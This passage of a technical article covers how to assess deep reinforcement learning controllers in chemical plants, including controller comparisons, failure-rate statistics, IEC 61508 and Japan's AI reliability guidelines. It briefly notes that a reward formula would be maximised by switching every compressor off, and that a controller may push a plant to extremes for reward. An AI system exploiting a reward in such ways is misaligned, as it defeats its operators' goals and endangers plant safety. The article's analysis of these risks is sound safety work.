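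An assessor should also read the reward formula. The published formula penalizes electricity use, pressure above a reference value and switching compressors too often, but it doesn't penalize low pressure, so a controller that turned every compressor off would get the best possible score. Training presumably included some further condition, which an assessor would need to know.

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani of the University of Hertfordshire compared four DRL algorithms with a classical controller in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (2026). One of their test systems is a simulated chemical reactor whose output at first moves in the wrong direction after each control action. The classical controller, LQI, uses an exact linear model to minimise a quadratic cost and includes integral action. The DRL controllers trained on the same cost and received the accumulated error as an input,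 which let all of them remove lasting offsets.

| Measure | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise time | 3.9 s | 2.3 s | 1.7 s | 0.9 s | 0.6 s |
| Overshoot | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 12.6% | 34.5% |
| Settling time | 7.7 s | 6.1 s | 3.3 s | 5.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Gain margin | 40 dB | 2.14 dB | 2.51 dB | 1.90 dB | 1.83 dB |
| Delay margin | 1.70 s | 1.61 s | 1.58 s | 0.90 s | 0.70 s |

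The learned controllers all responded faster, and TD3 did so with almost no overshoot. But they have very small gain margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the plant's gain can increase before the loop becomes unstable. LQI's margin of 40 decibels is a factor of 100, while the learned controllers could tolerate an increase of only 23% to 34%. In the PID tuning test described earlier, the process gain rose by two thirds, which is more than those margins allow.

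Another of their tests, on a simulated underwater vehicle, had the opposite result. When the rudder was limited and the model omitted some dynamics, LQI became unstable but all four learned controllers stayed stable. The two results are compatible. A gain margin describes a linear loop, so for a network it covers only small deviations around one operating point. Rudder limits matter in large movements, so an assessor needs both kinds of test.

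The comparison favours the learned controllers in two ways. Agyei and colleagues trained each algorithm five times and reported the best result, but the network a plant's engineers train may perform worse than that. They also used the same cost weights for LQI on every system, so an engineer who tuned LQI for this reactor might get a faster response.

### What clean operation shows

A long record without failures is persuasive, and the rule of three shows how much it proves, here with 95% confidence:

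| Operation without a failure | Failure rate below | Average time between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 0.0036 per hour | 12 days |
| 1 year | 0.00034 per hour | 4 months |
| 4 years | 0.00009 per hour | 16 months |
| 34 years | 0.00001 per hour | 11 years |

The last row is HSE's limit for an ordinary control system. Four years of continuous operation is too short, by a factor of almost nine, to show that a controller meets this limit. The ENEOS column falls somewhat further short, because maintenance shutdowns interrupted its four years. Its controller may well be far better than the limit requires.

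Several plants could pool their operating hours. Nine identical columns running for four years each would reach the 300,000 hours needed for the last row. The calculation is valid only if all the units use the same controller under similar conditions, since a clean record on a column provides little evidence about a reactor.

Even on one column, the operating hours mostly reflect common conditions. Suppose a certain kind of upset happens once a year and the controller has handled all four so far. That record shows only, with 95% confidence, that the controller's probability of failing in such an upset is below 53%. Simulating the upset can provide much more evidence than waiting for it, if the simulator represents it well.

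The definition of failure also differs between the two periods. For the first 840 hours, the companies report no manual takeover and no off-specification product. For the four years, Sakura reports no "model-related problems", which is a looser standard. It might not count a controller shutdown after a sensor fault or a lost connection, even though the operators would still have had to take over.

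Companies are also more likely to publicize successful trials than failed ones. A controller that fails on average once every 840 hours has a 37% chance of completing an 840-hour trial without a failure. If five companies each tested such a controller, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of them had a failure-free trial to announce. An assessor should ask the supplier for the results of every trial of the product, including any that the supplier stopped early.

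IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety equipment that acts only when something goes wrong. SIL 1, the lowest, allows a failure probability between one in 100 and one in 10 each time the equipment has to act. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in 10, an engineer needs 29 successes in a row. Showing that it is below one in 100 takes 299. Real demands on the equipment are far too rare to provide this many trials, so engineers have to create demands in tests.

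Good statistics would not be enough for certification. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes development techniques for each safety integrity level instead of a failure probability, because that probability is hard to establish.

### Japan's guidelines for plant safety

The most detailed guidance for process plants is the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. It covers machine learning in general, and one of its five worked cases is a reinforcement learning system that optimises plant operation.

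The assessment begins with the plant's existing risk analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature rose. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists a clearer link to HAZOP among the main changes in the second edition. If the team finds that the learned component neither causes a dangerous scenario nor helps one spread, the company can use a simple table instead of a new safety integrity level (SIL) assessment.

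A HAZOP suits a learned controller well because the team can assume that the controller moves a valve to the worst possible position, rather than predict what the network will do. The team then asks what else would prevent an accident. For the example reactor, the team would assume $u = 1$, find that the reactor overheats, and require an interlock.

The simple table assigns a required safety level from the possible harm and from how much control people keep. The levels run from 0 to 0.2, and "full" means that the company needs a full SIL assessment:

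| Worst harm from a wrong output | Supplementary information for operators | Output that people confirm before use | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | Full | Full | Full |
| Other injuries that need medical care, or at least 10 million yen | 0.2 | Full | Full |
| Very slight injury, or less than 10 million yen | 0.1 | 0.2 | Full |
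| The same, if the people at risk can easily avoid it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a wrong valve position could cause repairs costing 5 million yen. A controller that only advises operators needs level 0.1, but once the company connects the same network directly to the valve, the table requires a full assessment, with much stronger evidence.

Conventional protection makes the requirement easier to meet. If an independent interlock limits the damage, the company can use the lower severity. If a separate mechanism, such as a safety filter, continuously monitors and corrects the network's output, the required level falls by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. The company must design that mechanism to functional safety standards, and a second neural network does not count as a backup.

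The full assessment can end in SIL 1 or in no SIL for the learned component. If the result is SIL 2 or higher, the company has to redesign the system so that other equipment performs the safety function. Even for SIL 1, the component must conform to IEC 61508, so meeting the guidelines is not enough.

A company must also show that it developed the component properly. For systems that optimise operation, this includes verifying the simulator and making sure the data covers disturbances such as weather. The company must also test the controller before start-up, even if the controller will keep learning afterwards. The guidelines warn that a controller may reduce stability if it pushes the plant to an extreme to earn more reward, and suggest restricting its output range.

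A companion document, the council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), applies the method to a distillation column run by JSR, which owned the ENEOS plant until 2022. This appears to be the same project. Engineers trained the system on simulated data, tested it on a year of plant data and restricted its output to the safe operating range. The system advised operators, who made the decisions, so the assessment does not cover the direct control that began ten months later. The guidelines recommend considering a change from advice to direct control in advance, because it can raise the required level.

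### International standards

International standards give less guidance. Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems. They name only a few standards that deal with machine learning in safety-critical uses, and one of these, ISO/PAS 8800, is for cars.

The gap concerns the protection layer, so a company can still use a neural network for everyday control and leave protection to conventional equipment, as ENEOS does. Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier."

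ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers this arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect equipment under AI control. It also covers AI inside a safety function and AI as a tool for designing one. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not address AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It discusses measures such as supervision that keeps a system within safe limits and detection mechanisms for switching away from the AI component. Because it is a technical report, it provides information rather than requirements, so a company can't be certified as conforming to it.

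### Where a learned controller is worth the effort

This assessment takes time and money, so the controller has to do something that PID control or MPC cannot. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *A Practitioner's Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications*, the abstract of a talk by Thomas Badgwell, lists five requirements for any industrial control technology: it must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible.

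A DRL controller can be offset-free if it receives the accumulated error, as the controllers in the Hertfordshire study did. A controller is nominally stable if it stabilises a plant that matches its model. Establishing this requires a proof or a restriction on what the network can learn.

Badgwell concludes that DRL is unlikely to replace PID control or MPC. He sees more promise in using it to tune controllers, to advise operators during upsets, and to manage disturbances that affect a whole plant, such as changes in the weather.

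ENEOS reached a similar position from experience. Sakura said the company "did not want to replace PID or APC where they already work well". The column partly fits Badgwell's list, since weather was one of its main disturbances, but its controller moves the valves itself instead of only giving advice. The controller took over work that people had been doing by hand, so the result does not contradict Badgwell's doubt about replacement.

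This choice of task also affects what an assessor should compare the learned controller with. Where PID control already works, the controller has to match a loop that engineers can analyse with standard methods. Where operators make the adjustments, the assessor should compare the controller's errors with theirs, which also cause off-specification product and alarms.

Some plant owners doubt that this leaves much room for AI. One told the Japanese ministries that, without a proper reliability assessment, it would trust AI only with non-critical equipment, which might not need the maintenance at all. The ENEOS column falls between critical and non-critical equipment because it affects quality and energy use, but conventional interlocks protect it if the controller fails.

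### After retraining or a change to the plant

An assessment applies to one version of the network on one version of the plant, and ISO/IEC's report warns that continued learning undermines it. Which evidence engineers have to renew depends on the change:

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New network weights | Proofs about the override and the fallback controller | Static checks, closed-loop proofs, simulated tests, operating hours |
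| New or modified plant equipment | Static checks of the network | Model error bounds, simulator, closed-loop proofs, override, operating hours |
| New feed or setpoint range | Results for the old range | All of these for the new range |
| Retuned fallback controller | Static checks of the network | The proof of the fallback and the point at which the override switches to it |

After light retraining, an engineer may be able to keep part of the old proof. Suppose the proof shows that the example reactor stays between −4 and 4 under the old network with disturbances of up to 0.2, and a network verifier shows that the new network's action differs from the old one's by at most 0.1 over that range. The difference acts like a disturbance, so the old proof still holds if real disturbances stay below 0.1. If the networks differ by more than 0.2 anywhere in that range, the engineer needs a new proof.

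A change to the plant can destabilize the control loop even if the network stays the same. Cleaning a heat exchanger might increase the effect of each control action by 30%. Three of the four learned controllers in the Hertfordshire reactor study would then be unstable, because their gain margins allow an increase of only 23% to 28%.

The Japanese guidelines call for the model to be updated, tested and accepted again whenever equipment or operating procedures change. ENEOS instead kept the same controller after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa presents its continued success as a sign of robustness. The static checks remain valid if the network is unchanged, but the controller's success became known only after the restart. Before the restart, an engineer should update the simulator with the modifications, repeat the tests and check that the rule-based limits still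 suit the plant. Running the controller in advisory mode for a short period before returning it to closed loop would also help reveal errors in the updated simulator.

The count of failure-free hours also restarts, unless the engineer can show that the change does not affect the loop. A plant that modifies its equipment at every annual shutdown never collects more than 8,760 hours on one version. At best, those hours support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.00034 per hour, which is 34 times HSE's limit. If the company retrains the network every month, operation alone can at best support a limit of about 0.004 per hour, or one failure every ten days.
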